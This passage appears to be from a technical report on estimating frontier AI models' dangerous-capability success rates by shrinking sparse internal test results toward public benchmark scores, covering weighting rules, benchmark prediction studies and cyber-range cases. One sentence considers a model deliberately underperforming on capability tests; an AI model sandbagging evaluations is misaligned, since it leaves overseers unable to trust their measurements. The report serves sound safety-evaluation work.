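| Cross-validation, one task at a time | 0.46 | 24.6% |
| Cross-validation, ten parts | 0.44 | 24.4% |
| AICc | 0.41 | 24.1% |
| Test-then-pool | 0.07 | 20.7% |

The test relies on a normal approximation, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against such approximations with fewer than a few hundred results. An exact calculation agrees with the approximation here, giving a model with a true success rate of 20% about a 9% chance of solving 12 or more of 40 tasks. But a non-significant result from 40 tasks is weak evidence that the gap is small, and using test-then-pool means treating it as strong evidence.

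The rule is also unstable, because one more solved task can move the estimate by 16.5 points. If the model had solved 14 tasks, the difference would still not be significant and the combined estimate would be 21.0%. If it had solved 15, the difference would be significant and the estimate would be 37.5%. Under the plug-in rule, the same extra task would move the estimate from 32.0% to 34.7%.

Bias adjustment has a milder version of this problem. If the model had solved 11 tasks instead of 12, the internal estimate would fall by 2.5 points but the bias-adjusted one would fall by 3.9, to 20.9%, because the rule would also shrink the estimate more. Bias adjustment is also sensitive to V_A, which is 1.9 times as large if the 40 tasks come in the ten correlated families described earlier. The 10-point difference is then no bigger than noise alone would typically produce, and the bias-adjusted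 estimate drops from 24.8% to 20.4%, while the plug-in estimate drops only from 26.6% to 25.1%. A developer that uses cross-validation on tasks like these should hold out whole families at a time, as METR did when it tested shared slopes. Otherwise near-copies of the held-out tasks stay in the fit, and the internal data look more informative than they are.

A developer with a limit of 25% could get an estimate above or below it by choosing between plug-in and AICc after seeing the results, so the developer should commit to a rule before running the tests.

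### How the rules perform as the gap grows

In the simplest case, where the errors are normally distributed and the outside rate is known exactly, a short calculation gives the expected error of each rule. The table shows this as a multiple of the error from internal data alone. It measures the gap in internal standard errors, each of which is 7.2 points in the running example.

| True gap | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
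|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 0.47 | 0.78 | 1.18 | 1.25 | 1.18 |
| Bias-adjusted plug-in | 0.33 | 0.86 | 1.45 | 1.41 | 1.24 |
| Test-then-pool | 0.28 | 1.26 | 2.44 | 1.95 | 1.21 |
| Outside estimate only | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 |

When there is no gap, plug-in reduces error less than the other methods, but it never increases error by much more than a quarter of the original. Test-then-pool increases error most at gaps of about two standard errors, or 14 points here, which are large enough to matter but which the test misses about half the time.

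The earlier simulations by Chen and colleagues, with 100 internal and 1,000 outside observations, showed the same pattern. Test-then-pool had the largest worst-case error of the adaptive rules, followed by cross-validation with five parts, cross-validation with ten, AICc, cross-validation one observation at a time, and plug-in, which had the smallest. AICc and one-at-a-time cross-validation performed almost identically. No rule beat another at every gap. Cross-validation with few parts had the lowest error when the gap was near zero, plug-in when it was moderate, and test-then-pool when it was largest, because the test almost always detects a gap of that size.

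Pooling without any test had very low error when the gap was near zero, but its error grew without limit as the gap widened. With those sample sizes, the error formula gives 0.09 times the internal estimate's error when there is no gap, 3.4 times at a gap of two internal standard errors, and 13 times at four.

For a single dangerous-capability rate, the plug-in rule seems the sensible default among these rules. The more aggressive rules do much better only when the gap is near zero, and a developer rarely has good grounds for thinking it is. The plug-in rule's limited downside also matters more here than in something like an advertising forecast, where an occasional large error averages out over many decisions.

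### More coefficients favour stronger shrinkage

In a regression, the plug-in rule is to put estimates of the noise and of the gap in each coefficient into the error formula, then search for the λ that minimises the error. The table shows errors from the earlier regression simulations by Chen and colleagues, split by rule and number of coefficients, for the case with no gap. The outside data had twice the noise variance of the internal data, and the errors are scaled so that using internal data alone gives 1.

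| Rule | 2 coefficients | 5 coefficients | 10 coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Bias-adjusted plug-in | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| AICc | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Pooling | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Ideal λ | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

With five or more coefficients, the aggressive adaptive rules could reduce error more at little risk, since the adaptive rules all do about equally well at large gaps. Chen and colleagues left test-then-pool out of this comparison because with d coefficients there are 2^d choices of which to pool. They recommend plug-in for a single number and AICc or bias adjustment for a regression with at least five coefficients, which reverses what the single-rate results suggest. But they had 1,000 internal observations, and a developer with 40 tasks would estimate both the noise and the gaps much less precisely.

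Cross-validation has another drawback when the developer cares about the coefficients themselves. It picks the λ that best predicts held-out results, but a λ that predicts well on average can still allow an occasional extreme coefficient. Iwasawa instead chooses λ to minimise an estimate of the coefficients' mean squared error. In simulations of choice models with rare outcomes, this produced far fewer extreme estimates than cross-validation. Rare outcomes are normal in hard test suites, where a model may solve only two or three tasks of a given kind. If a model solves every task with some feature and fails every task without it, unpenalised logistic regression pushes that feature's coefficient toward infinity.

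### Weighting several outside sources

A developer may have several outside estimates, perhaps one from each of a dozen other model families, and each has its own gap. *Combining Past Experimental Data for Efficient Estimation* (Zhang, Ham and Jasin, 2026) studies this problem for companies that run thousands of A/B tests and want to use old experiments to estimate the result of a new one more precisely. It separates the average gap, which measures whether the sources are wrong in the same direction, from the spread of the gaps around that average.

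If every gap were known, adding a source could never increase the error, since the ideal weights could ignore it. Sources with gaps in opposite directions would be especially useful because their biases cancel. In practice, the analyst must estimate each gap by comparing the source with the noisy internal mean. Zhang, Ham and Jasin split the internal data, using one part (the "pilot") to set the weights and the other to form the final estimate. They show what happens as the number of sources grows.

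Suppose the true internal rate is 25%, but the pilot tasks happen to give 30%. If the sources range from 10% to 40%, some mix of them averages 30%, and the rule selects it because a mix that matches the pilot mean appears to have no gap. The sources are precise enough that this mix still averages about 30% on fresh data, so the pilot's chance error carries over into the final estimate through the weights. If all the sources had been between 24% and 26%, no reasonable mix could have reached 30%, and the error would not have carried over.

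With a very large number of sources, the error of this general plug-in rule approaches

(v × average gap + τ² × pilot error) / (v + τ²),

where τ² is the variance of the gaps and v measures the sources' own sampling noise. As the spread grows, the average gap matters less and the pilot error matters more. Some spread therefore helps if the average gap isn't zero, and Zhang and colleagues advise managers to look for past experiments that vary a little. That advice is hard to apply to capability testing, since the right amount of spread depends on the unknown average gap.

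The pooled version estimates one average gap for all the sources instead of a separate gap for each, and it weights each source only by its precision. The weights therefore can't overfit noise in the pilot, but they also can't make the sources' biases cancel. The gated version is test-then-pool again. It combines all the data by sample size if the sources' average is not significantly different from the internal mean, and otherwise leaves the sources out. It doesn't split the internal data, so it uses all of it.

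Zhang and colleagues simulated four combinations of average gap and spread, with 100 internal observations, up to 80 sources and 50,000 runs for each. The table gives the limits their formulas imply for these settings as the number of sources grows. Gaps are in internal standard errors, and errors are multiples of the error without borrowing.

| Average gap | Spread (standard deviation) | General plug-in | Pooled | Gated |
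|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| 0.2 | 4.3 | 0.97 | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| 6.3 | 1.8 | 8.2 | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| 6.3 | 7.5 | 1.2 | 4.5 | 1.0 |

The simulated errors generally moved toward these limits, though slowly when the spread was wide. In the last row, both plug-in versions still did substantially worse than no borrowing. The gated version looks very safe at large gaps, but the simulations don't include gaps of about two standard errors, where a test does the most harm.

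Part of the damage in the third row comes from splitting the data. The simulations used 80 of the 100 internal observations to set the weights and only 20 for the final estimate. The same split would leave a developer with eight of its 40 tasks for the final estimate. A large average gap is also a realistic worry for public benchmark results. If outside testers all use weaker elicitation, the results from every source will be too low, and adding a thirteenth model family won't help.

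The sources may also be useful only in combination. If the true rate is 30%, two families at 20% and 40% each miss by 10 points, but their average is exact. *Sufficiency-Principled Transfer Learning via Model Averaging* (Zhang, Liu and Zhang, 2025) builds weights for both situations and warns that searching for good combinations can backfire when many sources are already close on their own. The method needs only summary statistics from each source.

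### Shrinkage already tested on AI evaluation

Researchers have tried shrinkage on ordinary language-model benchmarks, though mostly with targets from the same evaluation. An early example, *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues, 2024), estimated the accuracy of four small models on each topic within a benchmark, where a topic might have only ten questions. It fitted a regression that predicts accuracy from the topic's text and the model's confidence and identity, then moved each topic's observed accuracy toward the prediction. The internal weight, here the weight on observed accuracy, is A/(A + V), where V is the topic's sampling variance and A is the typical squared gap between true and predicted accuracy.

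This is an **empirical Bayes** method, meaning it estimates the prior from the data. A averages the bias-adjusted plug-in estimate of the squared gap over 40 to more than 200 topics, so it is far more stable than an estimate from one difference. If A is 0.01, a topic with ten questions and a variance of 0.021 gets an internal weight of 0.32. With 50 questions, the variance is a fifth as large and the weight rises to 0.70.

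Fogliato and colleagues drew 1,000 samples from each dataset and compared the estimates with accuracy on the full data. On average, shrinkage had 30% less error than the observed accuracies and 20% less than the regression. Its 95% confidence intervals were about 20% narrower and mostly still covered the true value at least 90% of the time. The gains varied a lot. On text-generation tasks, error fell by 55% on SQuAD2.0 and 21% on TriviaQA, but rose by 60% on BIG-bench, where most topics had plenty of questions and the regression was poor.

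The regression pooled all four models, but fitting them separately made the method only slightly less efficient. The features that mattered most were the model's identity and its confidence. The shrinkage target was therefore close to the model's own average on other topics, which is a poor target if the model is exceptional in one domain.

Li and Ignatiadis (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation*, shrink toward a machine-learning model's predictions for the same items. They first use the items with known scores to correct the predictions' bias, then shrink each corrected average toward the average of the raw predictions. They tested the method on Amazon review ratings and galaxy images, not on language-model evaluation, but a developer with human scores for a few transcripts and automatic scores for thousands is in a similar position.

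For 200 products with a fifth of their reviews labelled, the error fell by 65% with an untuned predictor and by 86% with a tuned one. For galaxies it fell by 57%. The untuned predictor's own averages had 70% more error than the labelled data alone. A biased source can therefore still help if there are enough parallel problems to estimate how much to trust it. However, between a fifth and a third of the individual estimates got worse.

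Other work concerns pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which matters for dangerous capabilities because an attacker can try many times. The standard estimator doesn't work if k exceeds the number of attempts per task, as *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) points out, so ten attempts can't directly give pass@100. In *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*, Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues fit a distribution of success probabilities across all the tasks in a coding benchmark and use it to supplement the limited data from a few attempts on each task. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) does something similar with a more flexible mixture of distributions.

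The choice of prior can change the estimate a lot. As an invented example, suppose success probabilities follow a Beta(0.5, 4.5) distribution, which has a mean of 10% and many values near zero. If a model fails all ten attempts at a task, its observed success rate of 0% implies a pass@100 of zero, but its estimated pass@100 under this prior is 65%. If half of all tasks were impossible for the model, the estimate would be 23%. Verine and colleagues found that allowing explicitly for impossible tasks was particularly informative on one of their three benchmarks. In both papers, the target comes from one system's results on other tasks, not from another developer's model.

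*Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* (2026), an entry in a prediction competition, is the closest match to a developer's problem. It uses public evaluation results to set the mean m of a prior, then updates the prior with a few results on the target. With s successes in n results, the estimate is (s + 2m)/(n + 2), which is centred ridge regression with λ fixed at 2. On the running example that gives 12.4/42, or 29.5%, so the public results would hardly change the estimate. With two internal results instead of 40, they would get half the weight. Fixing λ avoids having to estimate the gap, but it discards most of what the public results might add.

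### When a domain needs its own penalty

A developer that tests five domains can choose one weight for all of them or a separate weight for each. For the earlier five-domain example, the table compares the errors from James–Stein, which gave every domain the same weight, with those from a separate plug-in weight for each domain. Errors are again multiples of the error from internal data alone.

| Situation | Shared weight | Separate plug-in weights |
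|---|---|---|
| All five outside estimates exact | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| All five off by two standard errors | 0.91 | 1.18 |
| One off by 20 points: that domain | 1.71 | 1.25 |
| One off by 20 points: each other domain | 0.57 | 0.47 |

Sharing one weight across domains works better when the gaps are of similar size, and its advantage grows with the number of domains. With ten exact outside estimates, a shared weight cuts the error to 0.20, compared with 0.47 for separate weights. But one badly matched domain is enough to make separate weights better for every domain in the group.

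Domains should share a penalty if the same people tested them with similar tools and there is no reason to expect a larger gap in one than in another. A domain needs its own penalty if the developer used special elicitation or fine-tuning there, if the public benchmark measures something noticeably different, or if a safety decision depends on that domain alone.

Domains that share an assumption about the gap can still have different weights. In the formula that Fogliato and colleagues use, A is the same for all topics but V varies, so the estimate for a domain with 50 tasks moves less toward the benchmark result than the estimate for a domain with 10. Domains need separate penalties only when A itself should differ.

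Regression software can also pull some coefficients harder than others. Iwasawa's penalty includes a weighting matrix that allows this, and Chen and colleagues show how to exempt a coefficient, such as the intercept, entirely. They also derive the ideal weights, but for five coefficients these form a matrix of 25 numbers that depends on all the unknown gaps, and forty tasks are too few to estimate it. A developer with a few dozen results can probably justify at most two penalties, one for the domain that matters most and one for the rest.

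## Why public results can mislead about an internal model

The rules for setting the internal weight all start from the observed difference between the two estimates, which is imprecise when it comes from 40 tasks. A developer usually also knows how its own tests differ from the public ones and how its new model differs from older ones. From this it can rarely tell the size of the gap, but it can often tell the direction. Most of the causes below make the outside estimate too low, so they tend to add up instead of cancelling, and they make the model look less dangerous than it is. The main exceptions are contaminated benchmarks and public tests that allow many attempts.

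### A new model stronger than the public ones

Developers run dangerous-capability tests on their newest models, which are often stronger than every model in the public data. Shrinking toward public results then pulls the estimate down.

Suppose public models average 40% on a test, and their true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. A new model answers 50 questions, which gives a standard error of about 7 points. If the new model comes from the same group as the public models, the best estimate keeps 100/(100 + 49) = 0.67 of the distance between its measured score and the public average. Shrinking the score this way lowers the typical error from 7 points to 5.7. But if the new model's true score is 70%, the same rule gives 60% on average, which is 10 points too low.

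Research on *benchmark prediction* has measured this effect. Benchmark prediction estimates a new model's score on a whole benchmark from its answers to a few questions, using known models' answers to all of them. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with results from at least 84 models on each benchmark and 50 answers allowed from each new model. They first drew the known and new models at random from the same pool, then repeated the test with the weakest half as the known models and the top 30% as the new ones. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, ran a similar comparison on seven language-model benchmarks, with 30 known models and a tenth of each benchmark's questions.

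The table gives average absolute errors in percentage points. The columns for 50 questions come from the 2025 study, and the columns for a tenth of the questions come from the 2026 study.

| Method | 50 questions, similar models | 50 questions, stronger models | A tenth of questions, similar models | A tenth of questions, stronger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of a random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
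| Ridge regression, best of 10,000 random samples | 2.7 | 12.8 | 1.9 | 10.5 |
| Kernel ridge regression, most informative questions | – | – | 1.5 | 10.5 |
| gp-IRT | 3.3 | 4.7 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| AIPW | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 |

Borrowing works well for similar models. Even a plain ridge regression on 50 random questions had an error of only 2.9 points, which a simple average needed more than 100 questions to match. The error of Bowyer and colleagues' best method stayed at 1.5 points when they left out a whole model family, such as Qwen or Llama, so the new models didn't have to come from a familiar developer.

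The plain ridge regression's error rose from 2.9 to 13.6 points for stronger models, and more data barely reduced it. With 200 questions, the regression was still off by 11.1 points, compared with 2.0 for the simple average. This suggests bias, since sampling noise would have shrunk. Bowyer and colleagues found that their method tended to score the best models too low and the worst too high.

The simple shrinkage example can't explain all of this, because its bias falls to about 3 points with 200 questions. The way regression treats hard questions is probably part of the explanation. If every known model failed a question, the data can't show how much a success on it should change the estimate, so ridge regression leaves its coefficient at zero. A new model that solves the question then gets no credit for it. Dangerous-capability suites contain many tasks that no earlier model has solved,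 and a jump in a new model's capability would show up on those tasks.

The regression also ranked stronger models less accurately. The method with the lowest error on similar models put 8% of pairs in the wrong order when the models were similar and 24% when they were stronger. A random sample got about 12% wrong in both cases. So a developer that only wants to know whether its new model beats the last one could still be misled.

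Predicting the top 30% of models from the weakest half leaves a gap between the two groups that may be larger than a normal step between releases. Bowyer and colleagues therefore also tried known models drawn from the weakest 70%, which removes the gap. Their best method for similar models was still off by 7.6 points, compared with 3.1 for a random sample.

### Two methods that held up better

Of the methods in the table, gp-IRT is the closest to the estimator discussed so far. It combines a direct estimate from the sampled questions with a prediction from item response theory, and gives the direct estimate a weight of

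b² / (b² + σ²/4n),

where b is the typical error of the prediction and σ²/4n stands for the sampling variance. This is nearly the formula for the best internal weight, with b² in place of V_B + δ².

However, the method measures b on the known models. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the item response prediction alone was off by 3.5 points for similar models and 5.1 for stronger ones. With 50 questions and a variance of 0.25 per question, those errors imply weights of about 0.5 and 0.7. A developer that measured b on older models would therefore use a weight of about 0.5 when it needed about 0.7. This may be why gp-IRT did much better than a random sample on similar models but slightly worse on stronger ones.

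AIPW (augmented inverse propensity weighting) was the only method that did better than the random sample for stronger models in both studies. It estimates the new model's level from that model's own answers and uses other models' results only to correct for an unusually easy or hard sample.

Suppose older models have attempted 400 internal tasks, while the new model has attempted 40 of them and solved 30% of those. A regression fitted on those 40 results predicts the new model's success on each task from the older models' results. Its predictions average 28% on the 40 tasks and 25% on the other 360, so the 40 tasks were slightly easier than the rest. The estimate is 30 + 0.9 × (25 − 28) = 27.3%, where 0.9 is the share of tasks the new model hasn't tried. If every prediction were 10 points too low, the estimate wouldn't change, because the error would cancel in the subtraction.

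That protection limits how much AIPW helps. In the tests with stronger models, AIPW was more accurate than the random sample on 18 of 19 benchmarks, but with 50 questions it reduced the average error only from 4.6 to 4.0 points, and with 200 the advantage almost disappeared. In Bowyer and colleagues' version, the two methods' confidence intervals overlapped. AIPW also needs a stock of tasks that older models have attempted and the new one hasn't. It would help a developer whose main cost is running the new model, but not one that has been able to write only 40 tasks.

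### Release dates and similar peers

Results are more encouraging for predicting whole benchmark scores from other benchmark scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Their method, BenchPress, predicts the log-odds of each score by combining a level for the model, a level for the benchmark, and a correction based on two underlying factors. When they hid half of each model's scores, the median prediction error was 4.6 points.

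If the errors were normally distributed, that median would mean a standard error of about 6.8 points, slightly better than the 7.2 points a developer gets from 40 tasks. The best internal weight would be about 0.47, and borrowing would roughly halve the mean squared error. But the real errors have heavier tails. The 90% prediction intervals were about 27 points wide, equivalent to a standard error of 8.2, which would raise the best internal weight to about 0.56. An outside prediction of this quality is worth between 30 and 45 internal tasks. That gain is substantial, but much smaller than it would be with no gap and the running example's outside standard error of 2 points.

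Zeng and Papailiopoulos also predicted the scores of 27 new releases using only models released before them. The median error was 9.2 points with one of the new model's own scores revealed, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. The figures for five and ten understate the prediction error, because each revealed score counts as an error of zero. Grok 3 Beta has only 21 scores in the data, so revealing ten makes nearly half of its errors zero, and its median error of 0.5 is roughly the smallest error among the 11 scores that were predicted. The effect is much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has 79 scores. Its median error was 7.0 points with five scores revealed and 5.7 with ten.

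Even so, BenchPress did far better on new models than the regressions in the earlier table. One likely reason is that it estimates a new model's overall level from that model's own scores and shrinks only the correction added to that level. METR's shared-slope fit also did not shrink the level.

Predictions got worse when the researchers removed close peers, meaning models whose scores had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the target model's (p = 0.004 for the absolute error). Predictions for the newest third of models were better when the researchers used training data from the middle third of the release timeline than from the oldest third (p = 0.002). Removing other models from the same company had no clear effect, although the result on one of the two error measures only just missed the study's 0.01 cut-off. A developer should therefore refit its outside estimate as new models appear,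 and care more about whether a public model has a similar pattern of scores than about who made it.

High-scoring models were also easier to predict than low-scoring ones. Most of the high scorers had peers of similar strength in the data, which may explain the apparent conflict with the other two studies. The main problem seems to be a lack of such peers, and a frontier developer's new model may have none. Zeng and Papailiopoulos say that predicting a stronger model from weaker ones alone is outside the scope of BenchPress and that observational scaling laws suit that problem better.

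### Elicitation, attempts and checkpoints

If the developer uses better prompts and tools than public testers do, the outside estimate will be too low. The choice of testing software alone can move a benchmark score by more than 5 points, according to work that Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite, and random variation between runs can add 1 to 3 points.

Public results can make an estimate of an internal model's capabilities too high or too low when public testers and the developer allow different numbers of attempts. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. Most allow one attempt per task, but OpenAI counts one set of hacking challenges as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds, and it allows 16 attempts on its simulated networks. A model with a 20% chance of solving a task on each try has a 93% chance of solving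 it at least once in 12 independent tries. An outside estimate based on 12 attempts would therefore be far too high for a developer that allows one. The outside estimate will be too low if the developer gives its model more attempts or a larger token budget than public testers do.

Published results may also describe an earlier version of the model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, the earlier checkpoint finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and the later one in 6 of 10. The 30-point difference could be chance, since its standard error is about 21 points. But the later checkpoint also solved an industrial-control simulation that no earlier model had solved, and Epoch AI places it well above the earlier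 one on its index. Someone who shrank estimates for the later checkpoint toward the earlier one's results would probably underestimate the later checkpoint.

If a model deliberately underperforms on dangerous-capability tests, estimates based on those tests will be too low. When it does so on both internal and public tests, the two estimates can agree even though both are too low.

### Public scores with safeguards on

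Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that block them. Outside testers who use the public version may therefore measure the combined effect of the model's capability and these safeguards. A developer that tests with the safeguards off will see a higher success rate.

Refusals could lower public benchmark scores enough to make a more capable model look weaker. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that, in tests of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 59% of runs on its CyScenarioBench and GPT-5.6 Sol on 27%. If the models refused benchmark tasks at random at OpenAI's rates and each refusal counted as a failure, GPT-6 Astra's score would fall from 59% to 5% and GPT-5.6 Sol's from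 27% to 11%.

Refusal rates are probably lower on ordinary benchmarks than on OpenAI's test set, because OpenAI built that set from requests the model ought to refuse. But the example shows that better safeguards can make public scores fall while capability rises. A trend fitted to such scores could even show capability declining.

Dividing a score by the share of requests that the model accepted won't reliably correct for refusals. The model is likely to refuse the most harmful tasks most often, and those may also be the hardest. It's better to use only public results from tests with safeguards disabled, even if that leaves far fewer results.

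### Contaminated and saturated benchmarks

A benchmark is *contaminated* if a model saw its questions or answers during training. The score then partly measures memory, so the outside estimate is usually too high. This may not hold if the developer uses older models to fit a relationship between public scores and results on its internal suite, then uses that relationship to predict the new model's internal results. If contamination inflated all the public scores equally, the fitted relationship would already account for it. If the new model has had less exposure to the benchmark than the older ones, its public score will be less inflated and the prediction will be too low.

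noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a case that may involve contamination. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can exploit known browser vulnerabilities, but only 39.0% on a version rebuilt from vulnerabilities of the previous three months. Exposure to the older vulnerabilities during training could account for some of the drop. The newer ones may also simply be harder. The article itself treats the 100% as a sign that the original test is exhausted.

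A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models score close to the maximum. Two models at the maximum look equal even if one is much stronger, so a prediction based on their scores will be too low for the stronger one. Epoch AI thinks this is one reason some people saw little difference between Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Many of the early comparisons used benchmarks that were nearly saturated, and the gap only became clear on newer ones.

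The highest achievable score on a benchmark can be well below 100%. ExploitGym asks models to exploit 898 real vulnerabilities, but its creators estimate that only 60–70% of them allow the kind of attack that counts as a success. Epoch AI therefore treats 65% as a perfect score. The 42.4% that noze gives for GPT-6 Astra is about 65% of that maximum. In log-odds, this correction raises the score from −0.31 to 0.63. For a weak model that scores 5%, it raises the log-odds by only half as much. Leaving the maximum at 100% would therefore understate the gap between strong and weak models.

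Benchmark design can also exaggerate progress. Some benchmarks, such as Humanity's Last Exam, consist of questions chosen because the leading models of the time found them difficult. *Quick list of some ways benchmarks might be (accidentally) misleading* points out that this can make later models appear to have improved more than they have. The older models did badly partly because the questions were chosen to be hard for them. Shrinking a new model's estimate toward their results would therefore make it too low, even if the new model had exactly the same ability.

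### A jump in one domain: Mythos Preview

An outside estimate based on a general capability score will also be too low if the model has jumped ahead in only one domain. Epoch AI looked for such a jump in Mythos Preview. On Epoch's cybersecurity index, the version that Anthropic gave to partners in April 2026 was about seven months ahead of the linear trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Both models were above the trend, but the estimates of how far above are imprecise.

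As a rough conversion for the running example, if the cyber index rises 14 points a year, as the general index does, and the internal tasks have a slope of 0.1, seven months is about 8 points of ability, or 0.8 in log-odds. If the trend predicted a success rate of 20%, the true rate would then be about 36%, a gap of 16 percentage points. The ends of the interval give gaps of 6 and 33 percentage points. With an internal weight of 0.5, the break-even gap was 12.4 percentage points, so shrinking halfway to the trend would reduce error at the low end of the interval but increase it at the central estimate.

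This comparison is with a trend over time. A developer that predicted cyber ability from the model's own general scores might have seen a smaller gap, because part of the lead may have come from general improvement. Anthropic's index had started rising faster at about the same time.

The jump also covered only part of cybersecurity. Most of the benchmarks measure *exploit development*, turning a known weakness into a working attack. The evidence on finding new weaknesses is much less clear. Serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had launched a programme with up to $100 million in credits for partners that searched their own code, so more searching could explain much of the increase. In curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor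 vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploit development but that its advantage in finding vulnerabilities on a fixed budget is uncertain. Earlier models were already good at finding vulnerabilities. A developer who used public exploit benchmarks to predict how well a model finds vulnerabilities could easily get an estimate that is too high. Using public vulnerability-finding benchmarks to predict exploit development could give an estimate that is too low.

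### GPT-6 Astra and the Zero Energy range

A sharper jump came in December. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests on a simulated company network with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 completed runs and that an infrastructure fault stopped the 12th. The later GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs.

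The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI turned off the models' cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a set-up error gave the model a head start. The results therefore don't show how often the public version would break into a real company. The head start may have raised the Astra models' success rate, but if GPT-5.6 Sol had it too, it can't alone explain the difference between Sol and the Astra models.

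Suppose someone had estimated GPT-6 Astra's success rate by shrinking toward GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of zero. With 11 successes in 11 runs, centred ridge regression gives 11/(11 + λ), where λ is the penalty strength. The table shows this estimate for three values of λ. The last column counts the 11 runs as a single success, for reasons explained below.

| Penalty strength λ | Estimate from 11 runs | Estimate from one network |
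|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 33% |
| 10 | 52% | 9% |
| 40 | 22% | 2% |

The 11 runs alone give a 95% interval from about 72% to 100% for the success rate under these conditions. The estimates for λ = 10 and λ = 40 are far below that interval. A fixed penalty of 40 weighted the public result and the internal data equally in the running example, but here it gives the public result almost four times the weight of the internal data.

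An adaptive rule would have avoided this mistake. The observed difference is 100 points, so even with the largest possible sampling variance for 11 runs (0.25/11), the plug-in rule gives the internal data a weight of about 0.98, and the combined estimate would be about 98%. When the jump is this large and the internal tests are this consistent, the estimate can stay close to the internal data even if the target is bad.

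That settles only the success rate on Zero Energy itself. All 11 runs were on the same network, so they provide just one data point about how often GPT-6 Astra could break into well-defended networks in general. The last column therefore treats them as one success on one task. The plug-in rule is of little use here, because a single network provides no information about how much success varies between networks. The estimate then depends almost entirely on the choice of λ, and strong shrinkage toward GPT-5.6 Sol would nearly erase the jump.

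Most jumps are less extreme. On CyScenarioBench, the success rate rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. If a developer had 40 tasks of this kind and moved its estimate for the newer model halfway toward the older model's result, it would get about 43%, which is 16 points too low. The mean squared error of that estimate would be about 4.5 times that of an estimate from the internal data alone.

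Irregular's FrontierCyber results show that the gain from one model to another can vary widely even within one test suite. Success rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the hardest tier. A developer that added the 15-point rise on medium challenges to the older model's 14% on easy ones would have predicted 29% for the newer model, which is 34 points too low.

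## Checking similarity with few internal results

A developer may know which direction the gap between internal and public results probably runs, but how much weight to give the internal estimate depends on the gap's size. A developer with too few internal results to estimate the capability also has too few to test the gap by comparing the two estimates.

In the running example, the bias-adjusted rule gave an internal weight of 0.475. If the developer keeps that weight, borrowing increases error once the true gap exceeds about 12 points. The observed gap has a standard error of 7.5 points, so it is significant in a two-sided 5% test only if it is larger than 14.7 points. The test's **power**, its chance of detecting a true gap, is about 36% when the gap is 12 points and reaches 80% only at about 21 points. At 21 points, the combined estimate has 2.6 times the error of the internal data alone.

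A result of "no significant difference" is weak evidence of similarity. The test gives that result 95% of the time if there is no gap and 64% of the time if the gap is 12 points. Someone who thought these two cases equally likely should move only from 50% to 60% confidence that there is no gap.

Adding tasks doesn't solve this, because the gap at which borrowing starts to do harm shrinks along with the noise. With 146 tasks, the test would detect a 12-point gap 80% of the time. But borrowing at the same weight would start to do harm at a gap of about 6 points, which the test would detect only 29% of the time.

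Medical statisticians have the same debate about trials that borrow control patients from outside data. *Externally Controlled Trials* (2026), a review of these methods, argues that adaptive borrowing still limits the damage from large mismatches and should be judged against borrowing nothing or borrowing everything. That seems right, but it doesn't help much if the gap is 12 points.

### Reversing the burden of proof

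An *equivalence test* assumes that the gap is at least as large as some margin, and allows pooling only if the data show otherwise. *Comparison of Bayesian methods for extrapolation of treatment effects* (2025) credits Liu with proposing this in place of the usual test. At the 5% level, the observed difference plus 1.645 standard errors must be smaller than the margin. Here 1.645 standard errors is 12.4 points, so with a margin of 12 points the developer cannot pass the test, even if the two estimates are identical. The developer would need about 164 tasks for an 80% chance of passing when there is no gap.

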